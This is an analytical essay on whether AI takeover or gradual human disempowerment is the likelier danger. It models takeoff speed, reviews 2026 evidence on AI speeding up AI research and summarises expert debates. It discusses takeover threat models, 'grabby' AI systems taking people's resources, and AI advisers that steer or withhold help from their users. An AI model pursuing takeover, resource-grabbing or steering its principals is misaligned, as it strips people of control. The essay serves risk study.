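| Very long window | 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 26% | 22% | 52% |
| Long window, takeover half as likely | 10 | 0.15 | 0 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| Short window, high later risk | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 37% | 29% | 34% |
| Short window, alignment nearly solved | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 2.9% | 1.9% | 95% |

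In the short-window case, takeover is about ten times as likely as gradual disempowerment, much as the argument predicts. Making the window ten times longer narrows the gap considerably, but takeover remains more likely. If nothing else changes, the window has to last nearly 15 years before gradual disempowerment becomes the more likely outcome. With *g* = 0.2 instead of 0.3, no window is long enough, so a slow takeoff is not enough by itself to put gradual disempowerment first.

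A longer window might also change *m*. The forum post *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that, in a slow takeoff, many alignment problems will appear in weaker systems before AI can threaten humanity. It says that in a fast takeoff, the risk of takeover never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so most alignment research comes from people who were already worried. The Global Priorities Project also expects a slow takeoff to leave much more time for safety work.

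If the extra time halves *m* to 0.15, the chance of takeover in the ten-year case falls to 12%, and gradual disempowerment becomes the more likely outcome at 19%. Most of the drop from 29% in the one-year case comes from the lower *m*. The longer window alone lowers the chance of takeover to 24%, only because people have already lost control in some of the cases where AI might otherwise have taken over.

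The extra time could also have the opposite effect. In the future that Duvenaud considers most likely, partial disempowerment weakens people's ability to resist a takeover. If a ten-year window raised *m* to 0.45 for this reason, the chance of takeover would be 36%. The model would count all of these cases as takeovers, even though gradual disempowerment helped cause them.

The ranking can also change while the window stays short. With a one-year window and *m* = 0.3, gradual disempowerment becomes more likely than takeover if *h* exceeds about 0.39. Even with no window, the threshold is only about 0.43. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* gives one reason *h* could be high: competition among digital minds that copy themselves might eventually leave little for people.

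In these cases people still face the danger of takeover first. When *h* = 0.5, the chance of gradual disempowerment during the one-year window is only 2.9%. The other 34 percentage points come from worlds in which AI could have taken over but did not. So someone can accept that the danger of takeover comes first and still think that people are more likely to lose control through gradual disempowerment.

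A high enough *m* makes *h* irrelevant to the ranking. With a one-year window, takeover is the likelier outcome whenever *m* is above about 0.51, even if everyone who escapes takeover is later disempowered. Byrnes reluctantly gave 90% when asked for his probability that AI leads to disaster. The length of the window would hardly affect the ranking for someone who set *m* at 0.9, since takeover would come first even with a ten-year window, with a 73% chance.

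At the other extreme, someone might think that researchers will nearly solve alignment and set *m* at 0.02. Gradual disempowerment is then more likely than takeover (2.9% against 1.9%), even with a one-year window and no later risk. Both probabilities are low, so this person might reasonably prioritize other problems.

The formula depends only on *W* divided by *τ*, so shortening *τ* has the same effect as lengthening the window by the same factor. If people typically passed the point of no return after one year instead of ten, a one-year window would give the same result as the original ten-year window. With *m* and *g* at 0.3 and *h* at zero, gradual disempowerment would be more likely than takeover in a one-year window only if *τ* were about eight months or less.

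The formula probably overstates the chance of gradual disempowerment in very short windows. It gives people who have not yet passed the point of no return the same chance of passing it in the first month as in any later month. But they might have to lose their economic influence before they lose their political influence. If there were two such stages, each lasting five years on average, the chance of disempowerment within one year would fall from 2.9% to 0.5%, while the chance within ten years would fall only from 19% to 18%.

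The model also leaves out the time employers need to adopt AI. If they took five years to hand over most work, and displacement began only then, a ten-year window would have five years left, and the chance of disempowerment would fall from 19% to 12%. On the other hand, the model omits any influence people lose before the window opens.

Better estimates of takeoff speed would therefore not settle which danger should come first. Two people who both expect a one-year window can rank the dangers differently if one thinks alignment will probably fail and the other thinks people will lose control even if alignment succeeds. People who expect windows of one year and ten years can also agree that takeover is the more likely danger.

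## How fast takeoff is likely to be

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff assume that AI will improve its own software. AI companies make progress partly by buying more computing hardware and partly by getting more out of the hardware they have, through better training methods, better data and more efficient ways to run finished models. These software improvements don't require new factories or power stations, and AI now does a growing share of the research behind them.

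### The feedback loop in software

If AI systems do the research, every gain in software efficiency lets a company run more of them on the same chips, and the larger workforce can look for the next gain. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each gain takes more work than the one before. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the balance as a single number, *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The time each doubling takes, relative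 to the last, is therefore:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency is quicker than the last, causing a software intelligence explosion. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings increase efficiency about a thousandfold.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
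| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |

At *r* = 2, the formula would allow infinitely many doublings in about three and a half months, which is impossible. *r* has to fall as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do. A burst of progress is still possible if *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.7, the first three doublings would take only about four months.

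Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past gains in efficiency with past growth in research effort, and their results vary widely. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They also assumed that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster before the loop had any effect. They estimated a chance of about 60% that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the gains from better hardware.

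These are informed guesses. The historical data come from a period when people did the research and had more computing power every year, and nobody has measured *r* with AI doing all the work on fixed hardware.

The main objection rests on that difference. People test ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips. A company with a million extra AI researchers and no extra chips might just have a longer queue for the same machines. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies. Research labour could easily substitute for computing power in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

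Davidson replies that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips as the loop proceeds. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Efficiency gains like these can't continue forever, so a shortage of computing power seems more likely to limit the size of the jump than to prevent one.

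### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI has not yet fully automated AI research, but several organisations have measured how far it has got. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research division was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had grown too. The agents did very little high-level planning. More than half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

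OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become bottlenecks.

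The futurist Ramez Naam reads the same data as evidence against a fast takeoff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) measures tasks by how long they would take a person and looks at the length that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

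Naam has good reason to distrust benchmarks. In March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Notes* (short research updates) that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass a popular automated test. But an 80% success rate is a demanding standard for real requests. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as described, no AI can score higher, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can still save a lot of work if its answers are easy to check. Naam's comparison shows that AI is much less reliable at work than benchmarks suggest, but a rate that doubles in seven months isn't evidence of slow progress.

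METR also tried to measure the pace of progress itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their main estimate was that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

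The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check either judgement properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

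If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from software and from the computing power used in training, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total. Software research needs both labour and experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of the software speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers might have to work about ten times as fast.

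Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate. But she calls that estimate very uncertain, and it depends on METR's figure being right. The calculation also implies that a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles the pace of progress, so AI would have to increase that labour by much more than tenfold to produce the jumps that Davidson and Houlden consider.

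The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the index started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's scores sped up in the same way in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because they were not good enough then. The second speed-up might just be Anthropic getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

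This would explain why METR's staff got a lower estimate when they included every company. It would also mean the acceleration was a one-off step rather than the start of a loop. METR's staff agree that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but they think AI is the main reason progress is still fast now. They give their reasons in the redacted parts, so the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

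Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, looked for acceleration in four measures of ability. It found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but not in an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. That benchmark gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for those conditions. Progress may therefore have accelerated mainly where companies focused their training, which is some reason to doubt that all abilities will rise together.

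### A sharp break in training data

The most dramatic figures come from OpenAI's records of pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February, 7.1 times as fast.

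AI may have caused this by finding better training methods, or OpenAI may have fixed old problems, applied the ideas that had piled up and then used computing power it already had. In the second case, the break shows two years of ordinary progress arriving within a few months. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research.

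Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

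Loss can also improve faster than the other measures. On December 5, METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra text generated while working on a problem. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), this might explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. Until someone tests the hypothesis, a sevenfold change in loss is weak evidence about how quickly AI's useful abilities are growing.

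### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times as such data came in. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

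In August, the forecasters added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that this shortened their timelines only slightly. METR's assessment of Anthropic shortened them much more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the original scenario reaches five months later.

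All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather give up all human researchers, even the best in the world, than lose it. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

This forecast moved a long way in three months, and it could move back. It also relies heavily on METR's estimate, so if reasoning training explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, the main reason for the change no longer holds. METR's result did surprise people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

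Even an accurate date for superhuman AI researchers would not establish when the window starts, because companies can automate AI research before AI can do most other jobs, particularly physical ones. The software loop might then produce AI capable of taking over before AI could replace most workers, which would make the window negative.

### A sudden new kind of AI

Measurements of today's systems would give little warning if a different kind of AI came next. Byrnes expects that to happen and made the technical case for it in a series of essays in 2025. He argues that the human brain proves a better learning method exists. He thinks most of human intelligence comes from one learning algorithm, which the cortex runs nearly everywhere. The algorithm has to be simple enough for the genome to specify, yet people used it to invent farming, science and computers without any change to the brain's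 design.

Byrnes concludes that a small group could find an equivalent algorithm quite suddenly. Thousands of neuroscience papers already describe the brain in great detail, so researchers who understood the main idea could quickly fill in the rest. He guesses that the resulting AI could train and run at human level on something like a single gaming graphics card. He also expects it to learn each new job by doing it, as people usually do, so companies would not need a long period of collecting data or building practice environments to teach it each skill, as they do with AI now.

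Critics have challenged each part of this:

- Someone would probably build a weak, partial version of the new method first. If it were at all useful, companies would invest in it, and progress would look more continuous.
- The brain's algorithm may not be simple. Some of what matters may lie outside the cortex, or in how the brain develops.
- Language models may already have discovered much of what the cortex does. Several rival designs perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that most gains come from scale rather than from a missing idea.
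- If language models do stall, there may be no particular reason to expect a replacement within five or ten years.

Byrnes accepts that technologies with huge profit potential rarely appear long after they first became possible, but he gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. One reply to the last objection is that many more groups can now afford to try new methods using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. One estimate from the 2025 debate put the cost of that much computation at $200,000, falling to about $30,000 within five years.

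The weakest part of Byrnes's case may be his doubt that language models can go far beyond the human writing they imitate. Reinforcement learning lets them practise on problems with checkable answers, without a human solution to copy. It has already produced large gains, such as those from GPT-4o to o3. If language models keep improving this way, they might find the new kind of AI themselves. It would then arrive after AI had automated much of the research, and perhaps many other jobs.

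### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that progress could speed up enormously even if AI never triggers a software intelligence explosion. Humanity's total research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI's research effort is growing roughly 25-fold a year, as companies add chips, train models more efficiently and run them more cheaply.

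This growth hardly affects total effort while AI contributes much less than people do, but it dominates once the two contributions are equal. If AI's effort then grew only threefold a year, it would be 243 times human effort after five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this could produce a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade, even without a feedback loop in which software improves faster and faster.

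Scientists need laboratories, materials and time for experiments as well as thinking, so a hundred times as much thinking would produce less than a hundred times as much progress. But making a century of progress in a decade requires only about ten times the usual pace. The argument depends more on whether companies can keep expanding their computing power until AI matches human researchers. That expansion takes money, electricity and chip factories.

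This route to transformative AI leaves more room for gradual disempowerment than the others discussed here. AI might do most human work for several years before it could defeat human resistance. Governments would meanwhile face technological change at ten times the usual pace, so a law that took five years to pass would arrive after 50 years' worth of change.

### How quickly AI is replacing workers

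AI use is growing very quickly. OpenAI found that, among its business customers, the number of weekly users of its coding agent, Codex, had grown 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and recruiting, and fivefold in engineering since February 2026. The largest increases probably reflect small starting numbers, but they show agents spreading beyond programming.

Revenue gives a broader picture, since customers have to value the product enough to pay for it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026, which means doubling every four months. Growth has sped up partly because Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, has become a larger share of the total.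 Growth this fast can't last long unless AI takes in a large share of all spending.

Neither figure shows how many workers AI has replaced, since a firm may buy AI to help its staff do more. Employment studies from 2025 found small or concentrated effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used US payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no measurable effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

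Both studies predate the agents that companies use now, so they are a poor guide to the coming years. They do show that millions of people can adopt AI without losing much work at first. Employers might replace staff much faster once AI can do whole jobs rather than parts of them, but the data so far don't show mass job losses keeping pace with AI's abilities.

### Whether ability brings power equally quickly

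An AI could become far more intelligent than people without immediately being able to overpower them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that an AI's effect on the world also depends on its knowledge and on its control, meaning the actions it has the access and permission to take. A superintelligent system that needed a new weapon would have to learn things no one yet knows, which usually takes experiments.

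Luuk models this as a search through possible ideas, of which a fraction *q* are useful. An agent picks the best idea with probability *b* and otherwise chooses at random, so its chance of picking a useful one is:

b + (1 − b)q

An agent with *b* = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with *b* = 0.1, however hard the problem. If most ideas are useful, its advantage is much smaller. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in the physical world, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software. In the software case, requiring approval at certain steps cut the stronger agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

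These limits partly follow from the model's assumptions. In the model, for example, a clever agent can't invent a faster test, although human scientists often do. Luuk also allows that intelligence could bring power quickly in two cases. An AI might gain access to something dangerous that already exists, such as a weapon system, or it might find that digital attacks alone were enough.

In Luuk's model, a "fast" step takes between minutes and a couple of weeks, and a "slow" one takes months to years. His argument is mainly against a superintelligence taking over within days. If experiments delayed a takeover by 18 months, people might have a chance to respond, but the delay would be much shorter than the ten years or more that gradual disempowerment might need.

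### The likely length of the window

Suppose AI can do most human work, but it would take another three years of progress at recent rates to produce AI that could take over. At twice the recent pace, roughly what METR found at Anthropic, the window between the two would last 18 months. If AI had also fully automated AI research by the start of the window, Davidson and Houlden's estimates would give about a 60% chance that the window lasted less than a year. If ten years of progress were needed instead of three, the window would last five years at twice the recent pace, and with AI research fully automated, the chance that it lasted less than a year would be about 20%.

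Nobody knows how large the gap is, and it might not exist. Byrnes expects one invention to close it, and a software loop that started before AI could do most jobs might also close it. Needing physical experiments would widen it, and so would better defences against an AI takeover.

On balance, the evidence favors a window of months to a few years over one of a decade or more. A decade-long window would probably require steep diminishing returns in AI research, a severe shortage of computing power, or final steps to takeover that are much harder than replacing human workers. All of these are possible, and METR's figures for 2026 can't rule them out, because those figures describe an early stage in which people still direct the research. If the window lasts only a year or two, most workers would lose their jobs before it closes only if employers replaced them far faster than the 2025 data suggest.

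## Whether gradual disempowerment needs a slow takeoff

The argument for putting takeover first assumes that gradual disempowerment would take years. People who take gradual disempowerment seriously can answer that the process would continue if no takeover interrupted it. They can also question whether it has to take years, or argue that "gradual" means only that nobody seizes power, however fast the process is.

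### If AI never takes over

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, in which AI outperforms them at essentially everything and they have to keep effective control of the future. He considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome of Phase 2. It can happen without AI disobeying, misunderstanding its instructions, revolting or colluding.

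In Mowshowitz's account, competition pushes owners to give AI a goal, such as making money, and let it gather resources and pursue that goal freely. Each owner gets what they asked for, but people make fewer and fewer decisions about where resources go. He thinks this would happen even if everyone had a superintelligent AI that obeyed only them.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud similarly assumes that researchers make big breakthroughs in alignment around 2028. He expects employers to start seeing people as a liability. Letting a human surgeon operate would seem as irresponsible as letting a child do it. Investors would then have little reason to pay for education, and governments would have less reason to share power.

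He supports the last point with the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s. Armies of trained commoners with muskets had become more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants, so competition forced the elites to accept a better-educated public they did not want. Duvenaud thinks competition could push states the other way once educated citizens no longer make them stronger. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to outweigh people's interest in defending their rights.

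These pressures start when AI outperforms people, so a faster takeoff makes them start sooner. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2030 and never tries to take over. People would have to compete with superintelligence from 2031 if takeoff lasts one year, or from 2040 if it lasts ten.

A fast takeoff might also help people keep control. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a big jump in AI's abilities could turn out very well if everyone got the new AI on the same day and asked it what to do for the good of humanity. But he expects powerful people and organisations to get the best systems first and use them mostly for their own ends. He describes a race between AI gradually making it easier to coordinate and people losing influence. People keep control if they can agree on how to protect it before they lose the power to enforce an agreement. A fast takeoff would probably speed up both sides, so it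 doesn't clearly favour either.

### Whether aligned advisers would keep people in power

Greenblatt objected, in an online discussion with several of the paper's authors, that cheap and reliable alignment would let at least some people keep power. Even if they didn't cooperate, shareholders, board members and officials would want to keep their own power, so they would ask their AI whether a new way of running the company or the government would make them lose control. If it would, they would choose another. AI could still make all the everyday decisions, as long as the owners decided how to spend the profits.

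This builds on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with equally capable aligned AI could copy any strategy that would let an unaligned AI gain influence. They would then keep roughly the share of influence they started with. Christiano allows for some losses. If an unaligned AI had 1% of the world's resources and devoted all of them to gaining future influence, while people devoted only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. People would suffer that loss once and keep the other 90%.

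Greenblatt also thinks keeping people alive would be cheap. Feeding everyone costs around 1% of world output today, and that share would fall as output grew. Another participant replied that living as comfortably as people do now takes far more than food, and that firms with human staff would go out of business. If one firm spent $10,000 a month on a person and five AI workers while its rival spent the same on ten AI workers, investors would back the rival. Greenblatt accepted that everyone might soon be out of work, but claimed that some people would stay in control and could cheaply support the rest. He didn't expect the typical person to find this reassuring.

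Tom Davidson reaches a similar view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects people to own the AI systems and so receive the income from them. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could keep making copies until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them little to save. He asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could all lose power despite having honest superintelligent advisers. He thinks this could happen, but guesses that it is ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power among people.

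Kulveit replied in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a few dozen people don't control large states and corporations in the first place. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it, and he expects an institution's AI to do the same. If the US government's AI were aligned with the government as a whole, officials would end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. If it were aligned with the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

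In the discussion with Greenblatt, Kulveit imagined asking such a system for advice. The system politely confirms that the user is losing power and that only sweeping government reform would help. It then says that it can't advise on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems are monitoring it, and offers some mental health advice instead.

Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. These questions are hard to answer in the case of people who can rewrite an AI's instructions, so Kulveit's argument is more convincing when applied to ordinary citizens, who can't. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a government is unlikely to let the public use AI that could organise really effective opposition to it. The public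 might get restricted versions while the government's own AI does whatever the government asks.

Good advice also helps only people who want it. Byrnes suggested in the same discussion that there may be a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that faithfully satisfies unwise people's preferences doesn't make them any wiser. If half of a government's officials ask AI how to avoid banning tests for a new disease early in a pandemic, and the other half ask how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment, the ban may well go ahead. Developers could build AI that nudges people towards wiser choices, but then the AI would be steering the people who were supposed to be in control. Byrnes argued both sides and didn't settle on either.

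A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* found it hard to tell which of two points the paper's authors and critics like Greenblatt disagree on. The authors might doubt that everyone would get an AI that represents them, even if developers could provide one at no extra cost. Or they might think people would lose control even if everyone had one. A fast takeoff matters mostly for the first possibility, because society would have less time to decide who gets such an AI and to stop governments from restricting it.

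### One-time and permanent costs

The computer scientist David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, gave Greenblatt a simple example. Two teams, each made up of humans and AI, compete for power. Humans start out in charge of both and decide whether to stay in charge for the next week. At the end of the week, only the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same thing, provided its humans are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicted that team A would survive but its humans would lose power.

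Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive, and doubted that team B's condition would put it at much of a disadvantage. He changed the example to two AI companies that nobody else interferes with. Company A wants power to go to the AI systems descended from its own, while Company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. Company B starts anywhere from three months behind Company A to three months ahead, with every point in that range equally likely.

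If researchers have solved alignment, company B's AI can gain power the same way company A's does, then let the humans decide how to use that power. Keeping those humans alive takes a tiny fraction of the AI's resources. Company B therefore wins almost half the time, even if the winner takes everything.

If alignment isn't solved, company B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that a month's delay for safety work would give it a 50% chance of success. Success here includes getting AI that isn't fully aligned but is trying to become so. After the delay, company B is ahead only if it started with a lead of more than a month, which covers two months of the six-month range. Its chance of winning with humans in control is:

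2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of its original chance, a heavy loss. But company B is delayed only once, and if it succeeds, its AI can keep future systems aligned without putting the company further behind. Greenblatt thought the crux was that Krueger expected the alignment tax to be perpetual, while Greenblatt expected a one-time tax to achieve something lasting.

Krueger had given a reason to expect a permanent tax, which is that trusting even a perfectly aligned AI is reckless without strong evidence that it is aligned, and he expects such evidence to be extremely expensive. Developers who skip the checks would get ahead. An aligned AI might even tell its owner that it could build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. Krueger thinks people would take that bet. If they took ten such bets in a row and the risks were independent, the chance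 that every successor was aligned would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The distinction matters because a permanent tax compounds. Suppose companies A and B start with equal resources, and company A's resources keep doubling. Under a one-time tax, company B loses one doubling at the start and then grows as fast as company A. Under a permanent tax, company B doubles only nine times for every ten times company A does. The table shows company B's share of their combined resources in each case. The sizes of the two taxes are invented.

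| Doublings completed by company A | Company B's share with a one-time tax | Company B's share with a permanent tax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 33% | 20% |
| 50 | 33% | 3% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.1% |

After ten doublings, the two taxes have cost company B the same amount. After 50, a company paying the permanent tax has almost nothing relative to its competitor, even though its resources are still growing and its people might feel richer every year.

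The damage from a permanent tax depends on the number of doublings, so it comes sooner when growth is faster. Company B takes 50 years to fall to 3% if company A doubles its resources every year, but just over four years if company A doubles them every month. A one-time delay also does more harm when growth is faster, because a month's pause would set company B back a whole doubling instead of a twelfth of one. But company B wouldn't fall any further behind afterwards.

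Nobody knows which kind of tax developers will face. Greenblatt's view is more plausible if aligned AI can check and align its successors with little extra work, while Krueger's is more plausible if each new generation needs extensive checks of its own. A government could remove the disadvantage by requiring everyone to bear the same tax, but that would take the coordination that Krueger expects to fail. Greenblatt also thought "gradual disempowerment" would be the wrong name for the problem if company B lost because it had failed to align its AI.

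### Change at machine speed

The table assumes that AI can keep growing quickly for a long time. Raymond Arnold (Raemon) considers where that might lead in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*. He grants three optimistic assumptions: superintelligence has a moderate chance of being somewhat nice, experiments on near-human AI are reasonably informative about stronger systems, and defences stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively. But in his scenario, nobody halts AI development, and nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AI systems dominate the solar system.

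Arnold guesses that in this future most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. Some might upload their minds to computers, perhaps without clearly consenting, or have to leave their humanity behind much faster than they wanted. He considers 80 years very unrealistic and the optimistic assumptions unrealistic too. He aims to persuade people who expect society to muddle through a smooth takeoff.

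His argument relies on evolution. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and he expects at least some to be "grabby", meaning they try to take as many resources as possible. Their descendants will tend to be grabby too, and will end up with more than their restrained rivals. There may be enough for everyone for a few years or decades, but once AI systems have used up the spare resources in the solar system, they will have a reason to take what people have.

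Good intentions at the start might not prevent this. Arnold describes playing Factorio, a video game about building factories on an alien planet, and trying not to harm the native creatures. The only oil he could find at first was in the middle of one of their colonies. He eventually found some elsewhere after spending a lot more time, but he could see how much easier it would have been to destroy the colony. His experience shows how the temptation arises, but it isn't evidence that AI would give in to it. Arnold notes that a somewhat nice AI could modify itself so that it didn't feel the pressure. For this to work, its descendants would have to stay nice too.

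He expects AI societies to change hundreds or thousands of times faster than human ones. AI systems that care about people could agree on permanent safeguards, and he thinks they probably would. But if they waited a year to do so, the AI population might go through hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time and many generations. By then, the most powerful systems might no longer care about anything except resources.

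So the chance to prevent the outcome could disappear within about a year of such AI emerging, even if people survived for decades afterwards. How long they survived would depend on how quickly AI could expand physically. Duvenaud, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's. Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year or ten months at one a month. Factories, mines and power stations may not be able to double every month, however fast AI thinks.

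Human culture could also slow the process. Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that cultures often change radically because older generations die, which wouldn't happen here. A coauthor of the gradual disempowerment paper replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch, and that AI could make almost everyone lose influence in the same way. The coauthor also compared the cultural effect of spending more and more time with AI to that of mass immigration.

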